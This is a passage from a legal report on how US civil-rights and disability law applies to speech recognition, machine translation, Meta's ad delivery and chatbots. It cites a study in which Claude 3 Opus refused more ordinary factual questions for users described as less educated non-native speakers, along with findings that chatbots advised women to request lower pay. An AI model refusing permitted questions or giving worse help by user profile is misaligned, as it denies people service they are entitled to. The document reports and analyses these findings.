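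The Berkeley decree set no accuracy figure for captions. A decree between the same association and MIT (2020) required captions as accurate as those of a commercial captioning service. That benchmark rises as commercial captions improve. Neither decree binds other universities. The Berkeley decree was due to expire in June 2026, and the docket in Peterson's *United States v. The Regents of the University of California* (2022), updated in July 2026, lists no extension.

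### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Vendors usually describe the accuracy of speech recognition by its word error rate. To calculate it, an evaluator compares the software's transcript with a correct one, counts the words that the software got wrong, left out or added, and divides by the number of words spoken. Even at a 5% error rate, captions for a 50-minute lecture at 150 words a minute would contain about 375 errors in 7,500 words.

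The rate also counts every word equally. If software drops "not" from the seven-word instruction "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine", it reverses the meaning but is still 86% accurate, the same score it would get for harmlessly dropping "this".

The average also hides differences between speakers. In a 2024 study in *The Laryngoscope*, Robin Zhao and colleagues ran 850 recordings of 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people through commercial systems from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The average error rate was about 5% for the hearing speakers and 53% for the deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Within the second group, it was about 10% for those whose speech was easiest to understand and 86% for those whose speech was hardest. The sample was small and newer systems may do better, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

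Suppose a company uses such a system to transcribe 1,000 job interviews, and five of the applicants speak with a deaf accent. At the study's average rates, the overall error rate would be 5.2%. The vendor could truthfully advertise about 95% accuracy, although the software got half the words wrong for those five applicants. Comparing selection rates would not help them either, because the group is too small.

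Neither the overall average error rate nor the average for deaf speakers would settle an individual claim. An applicant with an error rate of 10% may have no complaint about the software, while one with a rate of 86% cannot use it at all. The ADA therefore lets a provider offer automatic captioning or transcription to everyone, as long as the provider gives an alternative to the people for whom the software fails.

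### An interview with software on both sides

D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language, began working seasonally for Intuit, which makes TurboTax, in 2019. By 2023 she had spent three seasons helping to lead a team of about 400 tax associates, with good reviews and a bonus every year. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager. The application included a video interview on HireVue's hiring platform, which plays recorded questions and records the applicant's answers.

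D.K. gives this account of her interview with Intuit in the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which civil rights groups filed for her with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC. She asked for a human captioner because she knew that the HireVue interview platform did not subtitle everything. Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles instead, but there was no such option when the interview started. She relied on the Chrome browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes when the recorded interviewer used complicated words. Intuit rejected her, and an email later advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

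The complaint combines two claims that need different evidence. The first concerns what D.K. could understand and requires no proof about an algorithm. An employer must provide reasonable accommodation during the application process unless it would cause undue hardship. Intuit could have offered subtitles instead of a captioner if they would have worked, but it can hardly rely on that option when the assessment had no subtitles. Intuit would also struggle to argue hardship, because captioners typically charge $100 to $200 an hour and the assessment took about three hours.

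The other claim concerns how the software processed D.K.'s speech. She alleges that HireVue's system can transcribe an applicant's speech, interpret the transcript with a language model and score the result against the skills for the job. An inaccurate transcript can therefore lead to a low score for communication. The ADA bars selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled individual, unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. It also requires employers to choose and administer tests so that they measure an applicant's skills and not the disability, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired ability.

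Communication is part of a manager's job, and Intuit could defend a test of it. D.K. answers that she had already managed people well through text messages and captioned video calls, so a low score would show only how well the software recognized her speech. But she has to prove that software scored her. Intuit and HireVue both denied her allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI assessment in the interview. Her main evidence is the feedback email, which she believes was automated because of its return address and generic wording. If HireVue is right, her scoring claim fails, but her captioning claim is unaffected.

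D.K. also alleges that Intuit had been warned twice. In her first year, software that checked whether employees followed their scripts marked her down because it misheard her accent. Her manager realized why, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat instead of fixing the scoring. In 2023 she told the head of the company's accessibility team that HireVue might exclude disabled applicants. Such warnings make it harder for an employer to argue that it tried in good faith to accommodate someone, a defense that can protect it from some damages.

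### Language access after July 2025

Access for people with limited English started from the same idea, that people should be able to use the service. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), San Francisco's schools taught about 1,800 Chinese-speaking pupils in English without extra help. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the pupils. It reasoned that giving them the same teachers and textbooks as everyone else was not equal treatment if they could not understand the lessons. Federal agencies later required the organizations they fund to take reasonable steps to provide meaningful access in other languages. After *Sandoval*, only the agencies could enforce the rules against discriminatory effects.

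In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order on language access. The Attorney General's July 14 memo, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), told agencies how to carry out the change. It withdrew the Department of Justice's earlier guidance to recipients of federal funding and suspended the department's language-access website, LEP.gov. It also told agencies to stop relying on Title VI rules about effects and encouraged them to consider which services to offer only in English. It did not require agencies to end any existing translation.

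The memo argues that language is not the same thing as national origin, so offering a service only in English violates Title VI only if the provider uses language to discriminate intentionally. It cites several decisions in support, including one that found no constitutional violation when police provided no interpreters for Hmong crime victims. A footnote acknowledges decisions that link language and national origin more closely.

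The memo also goes too far in describing *Lau* as "since overruled". In *Sandoval* the Court said it had rejected *Lau*'s reading of the statute, but it did not overturn the result. Three justices in *Lau* had relied on the agency's rules instead of the statute alone. That distinction protects few people now that several departments have repealed their effects rules. Pupils have stronger protection because a separate statute, the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974, requires schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers.

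Under the heading "Use Technology to Save Costs", the memo encourages agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to communicate with people who have limited English. If an agency considers a service critical to its mission, the translation should be accurate and carry a note that the English version is authoritative. The memo does not explain how to check accuracy. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reported that the government's own guide to translation technology told agencies that a competent human translator should check every translation. The department would not comment when Nextgov asked how agencies should manage the risk.

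The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that the order and the memo bind only federal agencies and leave hospitals' duties unchanged. This is right about Section 1557, whose regulations an agency can change only through formal rulemaking, but too optimistic about Title VI, because hospitals and other recipients face less pressure once agencies stop enforcing against discriminatory effects. The memo expressly preserves the duty to communicate effectively with disabled people, so a federal office that goes English-only must still provide a sign language interpreter.

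### A discharge note, question by question

Health care has the most specific federal rule on machine translation. Suppose a hospital sends home a patient who speaks only Spanish and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The doctor writes "Hold warfarin for three days", which in medical English means to stop taking it. The hospital's AI produces a Spanish note telling the patient to keep taking it, nobody checks the note, and the patient returns with internal bleeding. A court or an investigator would have to decide whether the hospital broke the rule.

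1. **Does the rule apply?** The hospital takes Medicare payments, so Section 1557 covers it. The patient is exactly the kind of person the language rule protects.
2. **Did the text need human review?** Under the regulation in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access, if accuracy is essential, or if the source is complex, technical or non-literal. A warfarin instruction meets at least the test of accuracy.
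3. **Did the review happen in time?** The regulation sets no deadline. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told providers in a letter that review should come "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. A review the next morning might satisfy the letter, but the regulation also requires language help to be "accurate and timely", and by the next morning the patient may have taken another dose.
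4. **Does the system's record excuse the hospital?** The general duty is only to take reasonable steps, so the hospital could offer test results showing that its system rarely makes mistakes. That may help on the general duty. It does not help on human review, which the rule requires however good the software is.
5. **Can the patient sue?** This is the weakest part of the case, because Title VI's limits on private suits probably apply. The patient would then have to argue that the hospital knew its unreviewed notes were dangerous and sent them anyway, and not every court would accept that as intent. Otherwise the patient can complain to HHS, which may do nothing, or bring an ordinary malpractice claim.

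The strongest objection to the human review requirement is that it may leave patients with no translation. A small hospital may have no Haitian Creole translator on a Sunday night, and an unreviewed translation may be safer than a note in English. HHS's phrase "as soon as practicable" seems to allow for this. The hospital could hand over the machine translation, tell the patient that nobody has checked it, and call after the review.

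Older measurements show why HHS wanted a reviewer. In 2019, Elaine Khoong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 100 sets of emergency department instructions, totaling 647 sentences, that they had run through Google Translate. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained mistakes that could have caused significant harm. Patients receive the whole set of instructions, which averaged six or seven sentences. If mistakes fell at random, about 12% of the Spanish sets and 42% of the Chinese sets would have contained at least one such mistake.

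Current language models translate far better than that system did. But if even one sentence in 1,000 were dangerous, a hospital that sends 20,000 such notes a year would still give about 130 patients a dangerous instruction. Each of those patients could reasonably say that the hospital had failed to communicate with them, even if the hospital could reasonably describe its system as 99.9% safe.

The rule treats speech differently from text. HHS describes machine translation as "text based", according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, so the provision on human review does not fit an AI system that interprets a conversation aloud. Review would also come too late if the patient had already consented to surgery. Instead, when a patient needs interpretation, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter. The regulation does not specify that the interpreter must be human,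 as it does for translators, but its provisions on remote interpreting require a video picture large enough to show the interpreter's face, which suggests that the drafters had a person in mind. The patient may decline the interpreter and use an app.

Suppose the patient is deaf, signs fluently and reads English poorly, and the hospital provides only a written English note. The patient can ask a court to order the hospital to provide interpreters and does not have to prove intentional discrimination, though the court will usually require a real likelihood that the patient will return to that hospital. Damages are harder to get. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), brought by a deaf and legally blind woman whose physical therapy provider refused to supply a sign language interpreter, the Supreme Court held that victims cannot recover damages for emotional distress under Section 504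 or Section 1557. Distress is often the main harm when someone cannot understand a doctor, so private lawyers have little financial reason to take many valid claims.

### Telephone agents, chatbots and websites

Federal rules already require a public body's automated system for receiving and directing calls to provide "effective real-time communication" with people who use text telephones or relay services (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). In a relay call, an operator reads aloud what a deaf caller types and types back the reply. The Justice Department wrote the rule for voicemail and menus that ask callers to press a number, but its wording also fits an AI agent that answers the phone. An agent that hangs up because the operator's pauses are too long would violate the rule.

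In 2024 the department adopted a technical standard for state and local governments' web content and mobile apps, including content that contractors supply. These must meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, the middle of its three levels. A county that licenses a chatbot for benefits questions is therefore responsible for whether a blind resident can use it. The resident must be able to operate it from the keyboard, and the page must be coded so that screen reader software announces each new reply. Otherwise the resident may not know that a reply has appeared.

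Governments serving 50,000 or more people originally had to comply with the Department of Justice's web rule by April 24, 2026. Four days before the deadline, the department postponed it to April 26, 2027, and gave smaller governments and special districts until April 26, 2028. In May, HHS also delayed its own web rule for the organizations it funds by one year. The Department of Justice explained in *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) that it had overestimated both governments' resources and the available technology. It concluded that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". It also worried that governments were using AI to produce large amounts of new content that might be inaccessible.

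Disability organizations objected that the rule had taken 14 years to write and already gave governments an undue burden defense. The department answered that governments should not have to go through lawsuits to use that defense. Its concern about the limits of AI is reasonable, but nine months earlier it had encouraged other agencies to use AI for translation without offering a way to check the results. Although translating a form is a different task from repairing a badly coded one, the people responsible may not notice errors in either.

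The older duty still applies during the delay. A blind resident who cannot use the county's chatbot today can still demand effective communication, though the department acknowledged that people may have to request accessible versions of documents and wait for them. The older duty also covers some problems that the technical standard does not. A chatbot can meet every WCAG requirement and still give a person with an intellectual disability answers too complicated to follow.

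Some companies sell software that promises to make a website accessible automatically. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused one of them, accessiBe, of falsely claiming that its AI-powered plug-in could make any website comply with WCAG. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC made the order final that April. The order bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence to support the claim. The FTC's case protected the businesses that bought the plug-in, so a blind customer who cannot check out on one of their websites still has to bring a claim against the business that runs it.

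## Do the duties reach advertising algorithms and general-purpose chatbots?

Mary Louis and Derek Mobley each had a rejection to challenge. Someone who is never shown an ad for an apartment has no rejection to challenge and usually doesn't know the ad existed, and a woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request isn't applying to it for anything. A model can treat groups unequally in both situations, but most civil rights statutes bind employers, lenders, public bodies and recipients of federal money, and the company that runs the model may be none of these.

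### How delivery skews an audience

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram, both owned by Meta, first decides who is eligible to see an ad, such as all adults within 20 miles of a building. The budget rarely covers everyone eligible, so Meta decides which of them see it. Each time Meta can show a user an ad, it runs an automated auction among the ads competing for that user. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the ad with the highest total value wins. That value is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, plus a score for the ad's quality.

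Suppose an employer offers $2 for each click on an ad for a warehouse job, and Meta's model predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad is worth 4 cents each time it is shown to a man and 3 cents each time it is shown to a woman. If the best competing ad is worth 3.5 cents for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for a man and none for a woman, even though the employer wanted to reach both men and women and the predictions differed by only half a percentage point. Real competing bids vary, so the skew is usually partial. Competition can also cause a skew by itself. In 2019 Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported in *Management Science* that a gender-neutral ad for careers in science and technology reached more men than women because advertisers in general paid more to reach young women.

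### United States v. Meta

The federal government challenged this kind of delivery under the Fair Housing Act. HUD opened the case in 2018, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta in federal court in New York. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) objected to three practices:

- Until 2019, Meta let housing advertisers include or exclude users by sex, or by categories such as "multicultural affinity" that stood in for race.
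- Its Lookalike Audience tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. In 2019 Meta settled with civil rights groups and introduced a version for housing, job and credit ads that ignored gender, age and zip code. When researchers gave the tool a list of only men, the old version delivered the ad to an audience that was 99% male. The new one's audience was still more than 95% male.
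- Its delivery algorithms drew on data that reflected race, sex and religion to predict who would engage with a housing ad, even if the advertiser had not targeted anyone by trait.

The department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. To support the claim about delivery, it bought more than 150 ads for real homes in two neighboring New York towns, one more than 60% Black and the other more than 90% white. The eligible audience had equal numbers of Black and white users, similar in income, age and sex. Meta delivered the ads more than 80,000 times, showing homes in the mostly white town disproportionately to white users and homes in the mostly Black town disproportionately to Black users. Further tests indicated that users' expressed interest in living in one of the towns did not explain the difference.

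The Fair Housing Act suits a claim like the one against Meta because it covers more than landlords, but no judge decided whether Meta had violated it. The two sides filed a settlement with the complaint, and the court approved it six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available and about what it earned from advertising every half minute in 2021.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System.

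1. Meta estimates the makeup of the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days. People who see more ads count for more.
2. Once the ad is running, Meta repeatedly measures who has seen it. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code.
3. It calculates the variance, which is the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. If the eligible audience is half women and 60% of showings go to women, the variance is 10%.
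4. A model raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to narrow the gap. It receives a numerical summary of each user, but not the user's recorded sex or race.

The system corrects only the skew that ad delivery adds. If an advertiser chooses an area where nearly everyone is white, the eligible audience is nearly all white too, and Meta can match that audience perfectly.

In January 2023 the parties agreed on the share of housing ads that had to stay within variance limits of 10% and 5%. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, checked compliance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports results above every target for May to August 2024.

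| Variance limit | Target, ads shown at least 300 times | Result | Target, ads shown more than 1,000 times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse reproduced Meta's figures exactly, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied and had no records of individual users. In its tests on artificial data, the results changed with the cutoff used to assign people to racial groups.

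Imana and colleagues criticize the targets themselves for counting showings rather than people. An algorithm that shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The targets also give every ad the same weight, however many people see it. Using 32,867 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads, the researchers calculated that Meta could leave 79% of all showings uncorrected by exempting the largest 19% of ads. They found that the settlement allowed this, not that Meta had done it.

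They also ran 36 paired tests of the same ads with and without the system. The ads were for products such as golf, hair care and college courses, and the researchers switched the system on by declaring an ad to be for housing. Without it, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests that measured race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. But the ads run with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. When the researchers split an ad's budget instead, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

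Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues tested this with a hair product ad. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the ad's showings went to Black users. When the ad was declared as housing, that share fell to 43% to 44%, close to the researchers' estimate of the Black share of the eligible audience. When it was declared as a job or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%. The test covered one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the agreed targets were responsible for much of the reduction under the housing label.

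The Justice Department said the agreement with Meta would run through June 27, 2026. The agreement does not require Meta to keep the system or report results after that date. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the government would need a new case to enforce it.

### Job ads

A Dutch human rights body has ruled against Meta over the delivery of job ads, but Title VII does not clearly cover an advertising platform. A court held that Workday was not an employment agency because Mobley had found the jobs himself. That defense is weaker for Meta, which chooses who hears about a job. A plaintiff could also argue, as Mobley did about Workday, that Meta acts as the employer's agent. Meta would answer that it sells advertising space, as newspapers do.

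The employer is easier to sue than Meta. A plaintiff would challenge the employer's use of Meta's delivery system to recruit, and would compare the shares of eligible men and women who saw the ad. In 1991 a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a disparate impact claim over word-of-mouth hiring because the employer had only passively relied on its workers to spread the news. Buying ads is more active, though the employer doesn't choose the skew in who sees them.

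### Suing over an ad you never saw

In 2018 and early 2019 Neuhtah Opiotennione, who was 55, was looking for an apartment near Washington, D.C. Several property managers had limited their Facebook ads to people aged 50 or younger. The Fair Housing Act does not cover age, so she sued under local laws that do. In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case because she had not shown the concrete personal injury that federal courts require for standing.

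The judges noted that millions of people had not seen the ads, including many younger users. Facebook's algorithm might not have shown them to the plaintiff even without the age limit. The apartments were also listed on the companies' websites, and she had only scrolled through her feed waiting for ads to appear. On this reasoning, the more an advertiser lets an algorithm choose who sees an ad, the harder it is for anyone to prove that a discriminatory setting kept them from seeing it.

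The court distinguished *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), in which a plaintiff and a friend of a different race searched Facebook Marketplace for housing at the same time with the same criteria. The friend received ads that the plaintiff did not, which showed that the plaintiff had personally been denied them.

State courts set their own standing rules. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman without life insurance, alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and gender. She relied on California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers every kind of business. In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the California Court of Appeal found that she had standing as a user who wanted insurance and qualified for it. The Unruh Act generally requires intentional discrimination, and Facebook argued that its tools were neutral. The court disagreed because, according to the complaint,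 the tools used age and gender directly to decide who saw an ad, and it ruled that increasing profit was no excuse.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, called this conclusion "shocking". He objected that the court had treated targeting an ad like refusing to sell a product, and had ignored that insurers routinely price life insurance by age and gender. In an *Amicus Brief*, the International Center for Law & Economics warned that some correlation between ad delivery and protected traits is inevitable at Facebook's scale, and that plaintiffs could use it as evidence of intent. That worry seems overstated, because the court relied on the alleged use of age and gender, not on correlation alone. For the same reason, the ruling would help plaintiffs less if Meta removed both inputs. The lookalike test suggests that most of the skew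 could remain, but plaintiffs would lose their clearest evidence of intent.

Suing the advertiser alone can fail for the opposite reason. In *Shah v. Woodbury University* (2025), a 37-year-old man complained that the university had aimed its Facebook ads at women aged 18 to 24. Eric Goldman's blog post *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User* (2025) explains that Shah did not sue Facebook and alleged that its algorithm would discriminate regardless of the audience the university selected. The court therefore concluded that the university had not substantially helped Facebook discriminate.

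*Equal Rights Center v. Meta* comes closest to an outcome-based claim against ad delivery. The Center, a civil rights nonprofit, alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users, even when advertisers don't ask for this. The suit cites an academic study that used paired ads, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups behind it. No federal effects claim fits the case because Title VI binds colleges that take federal money, but not Meta.

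The Center instead sued under the D.C. Human Rights Act and D.C. consumer protection law. In July 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court let the whole case proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The Human Rights Act covers businesses with no physical location, and she found that the Center had plausibly alleged that the delivery algorithm caused a disparate impact. The consumer law lets public interest groups sue on behalf of consumers, so the Center did not need a user who could prove which ads she had missed. Like the early ruling against SafeRent, the order does not decide the merits or bind other courts.

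### Section 230

Meta's other defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Meta argues that it is protected because advertisers write the ads. The courts in *Vargas*, *Liapes* and the Equal Rights Center case all refused to dismiss on this ground, for somewhat different reasons.

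*Vargas* and *Liapes* built on a 2008 ruling against Roommates.com. The site had required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter listings. The court held that the site had helped develop the unlawful content by designing the discriminatory tool. Judge Williams reasoned more simply that the Center's complaint was about whom Meta chose to show the ads to, not what the ads said. The law firm Pillsbury objected that *Vargas* makes the law less certain and could discourage innovative uses of algorithms. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations, so Meta may still win with this defense in other courts.

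The Section 230 defense is weaker for a chatbot, which composes its own answers. Two March 2026 reports about investment scams on Meta's platforms suggest that the defense may depend on whether plaintiffs allege that the platform helped create the content. *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a ruling that Section 230 did not block a suit, because investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a court dismissed a class suit because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the ads.

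### When a chatbot gives unequal advice

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked chatbots what starting salary a job applicant should request, changing only the description of the applicant. In one example, OpenAI's o3 suggested $400,000 for a male medical specialist in Denver and $280,000 for an otherwise identical woman. A single pair is weak evidence because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, and the gap is far larger than those Keita and colleagues found. But Sorokovikova and colleagues also found lower recommendations for women across five other models, with the largest gaps in law and medicine.

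Chatbots can also work worse for some users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography of the user before questions from two standard tests of factual knowledge. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For *One Language, Many Gaps* (2025), Lin and colleagues hired speakers of African American Vernacular English to rewrite more than 1,200 reasoning problems in that dialect. Almost all the models they tested did significantly worse on the rewritten versions. Newer models may have smaller gaps.

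Whether any of this is unlawful depends mostly on who is using the chatbot and for what.

| Situation | Statute | Likely defendant | The practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer asks a chatbot how much to offer each new hire | Title VII | The employer | Setting pay from the chatbot's figures |
| A landlord's chatbot answers Black renters' inquiries less helpfully | Fair Housing Act | The landlord, perhaps also the vendor | Using the chatbot to handle inquiries |
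| A bank's chatbot steers women to worse loans | ECOA, though its coverage of effects is disputed | The bank | Using the chatbot to recommend loans |
| A state benefits chatbot misunderstands people with limited English | Title VI, but private suits require intent | The state agency | Relying on the chatbot for access to benefits |
| A general-purpose chatbot suggests different neighborhoods to Black and white home buyers | Possibly the Fair Housing Act | The chatbot company | Recommending neighborhoods by race |
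| A general-purpose chatbot tells women to ask for less pay | None | None | The chatbot's advice |

It is unclear whether the Fair Housing Act covers the neighborhood example. A real estate agent who steers clients by race violates the Act, but a home buyer can ignore a chatbot and search elsewhere. The chatbot company could rely on the *CoreLogic* ruling to argue that it had not itself made any housing unavailable.

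Federal credit rules have long treated a company that regularly refers applicants to lenders as a creditor for some purposes. A chatbot that matches users with lenders could fall under those rules, while one that only explains how mortgages work probably would not.

Some harms fall outside all eight statutes:

- lower pay advice to a woman from a chatbot that no employer is using;
- worse or fewer answers for people who write in a dialect or have limited English, if the chatbot is not part of a covered service;
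- a platform's unequal delivery of ads for colleges, life insurance or car insurance.

An AI developer does not become subject to Title VI just by selling its services to the government, because an ordinary purchase is not federal financial assistance. Disabled users may have a claim under the ADA if, for example, a chatbot's voice mode cannot recognize speech with a deaf accent. But appeals courts disagree about whether the ADA covers businesses that exist only online. State and local laws may reach further, as the Washington law does for Meta.

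A chatbot user who found a law that applied would have one advantage over Opiotennione, because the user could ask the same question again with a single detail changed and keep both answers. Ruling out chance would take many repetitions. If the chatbot refused 11% of the time for one description and 3.6% for the other, the difference would reach the usual 5% significance level only after about 95 questions with each.

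## How did federal agencies apply the duties to algorithms up to January 2025?

Between 2022 and January 2025, several federal agencies told firms what existing statutes required of new software. An agency can do this by regulation or by guidance. It usually writes a regulation by publishing a draft and answering public comments, and the regulation binds firms until the agency repeals it or a court strikes it down. Guidance only explains how the agency reads the law. Nobody can be sued for violating guidance alone, but it shows firms what the agency might sue over. New leaders can also withdraw guidance quickly, as they did after January 2025 with most of the guidance on this software.

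The heads of the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the FTC set out their common position on April 25, 2023. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems". They added in a note at the end that the statement had no direct legal effect and created no obligations. A law firm, writing on JD Supra, said the statement broke no new ground and read it as a tacit admission that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon.

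The FTC took the broadest position of the agencies. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices that covers most businesses, and it warned that using automated tools with discriminatory impacts may violate that ban. Under that interpretation, federal law could reach some companies that the civil rights statutes do not cover, such as the developer of a general-purpose chatbot.

Of the agencies' main documents on particular uses of AI, only the one on health care was a new binding rule.

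| Date | Agency and subject | Legal force | Statute | What the agency called for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | EEOC, disability and hiring software | Guidance | ADA | Accommodate applicants; don't screen out disabled people who can do the job |
| May 2022 and September 2023 | CFPB, credit denials | Guidance on an existing binding regulation | ECOA | Give the specific reasons for a denial, however complex the model |
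| May 2023 | EEOC, unequal selection rates | Guidance | Title VII | Check selection rates, including those of a vendor's tool |
| April 2024 | HUD, tenant screening | Guidance | Fair Housing Act | Use relevant criteria and accurate records |
| April 2024 | HUD, housing ads | Guidance | Fair Housing Act | Prevent discriminatory targeting and delivery |
| May 2024 | HHS, patient-care tools | Binding regulation | Section 1557 | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination |

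### Hiring software

The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022) answers employers' and applicants' questions with examples. In one example, a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment may unlawfully screen out someone who stopped work for medical treatment. In another, a blind applicant with an excellent memory will fail a memory test in the form of a video game, even if the test predicts performance well for most people. The agency also warned employers that vendors who call a tool "bias-free" usually mean that they compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the tool, which does little for disabled applicants because their claims don't depend on group averages.

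The EEOC also said that an applicant who tells a vendor that a medical condition makes its test difficult has requested an accommodation, even without mentioning the ADA. If the vendor does nothing, the EEOC said, the employer is probably liable even if it never heard about the request. The Justice Department published companion guidance that also addressed state and local government employers.

A year later, the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) addressed group disparities. It treated any tool an employer uses to make or inform a hiring decision as a "selection procedure" under the 1978 guidelines, so the usual comparison of selection rates applied. It advised employers to ask the vendor whether the tool lowers any group's selection rate, and whether the vendor relied on the four-fifths rule or on statistical significance. An employer could still be liable if the vendor's answer was wrong.

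The EEOC also told employers to consider combinations of traits. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for a job. A model advances 50 from each of the first three groups and 35 Black women. Women advance at 0.85 times the rate of men, and Black applicants at 0.85 times the rate of white applicants, so the model passes the four-fifths rule on sex and on race. But Black women advance at only 0.70 times the rate of each other group.

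The EEOC's most demanding point was that failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm considered during development "may give rise to liability". Development records could be used to prove that an employer rejected such an algorithm, which gives a cautious employer a reason to try fewer models. The EEOC encouraged employers to keep testing their own practices but did not promise to protect them from liability based on the results.

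Neither document was legally binding. *EEOC Issues Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Littler, notes that the full Commission does not vote on this kind of "technical assistance". The chair's approval was enough to issue it.

### Reasons for a credit denial

The ECOA requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Under a regulation, saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied these rules to complex models. A lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding the model is no defense.

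A lender can find the reasons for a denial by experiment. Suppose an applicant scores 580 and needs 620. The lender reruns the model several times, each time changing one input to a value typical of approved applicants. Lowering the card balances adds 30 points, removing recent credit applications adds 22, and lengthening the applicant's time in a job adds 3. The lender then reports the first two as the main reasons. But this test can miss the real reason when inputs carry overlapping information. The CFPB warned that such methods only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy.

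In a second circular in September 2023, the agency addressed lenders that choose the closest reason on its sample form. If a model rejects someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient income" would probably be too vague and inaccurate. The lender must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a main reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to explain why the factor counted against them.

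The duty to give reasons provides a rejected person with information that might reveal discrimination, but it does not require equal results. Job applicants such as Derek Mobley generally have no comparable federal right to that information. Congress wrote the duty into the statute, so it does not depend on the circulars. The 2022 circular is no longer in effect, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a consumer law center's record of the document.

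### Tenant screening and housing ads

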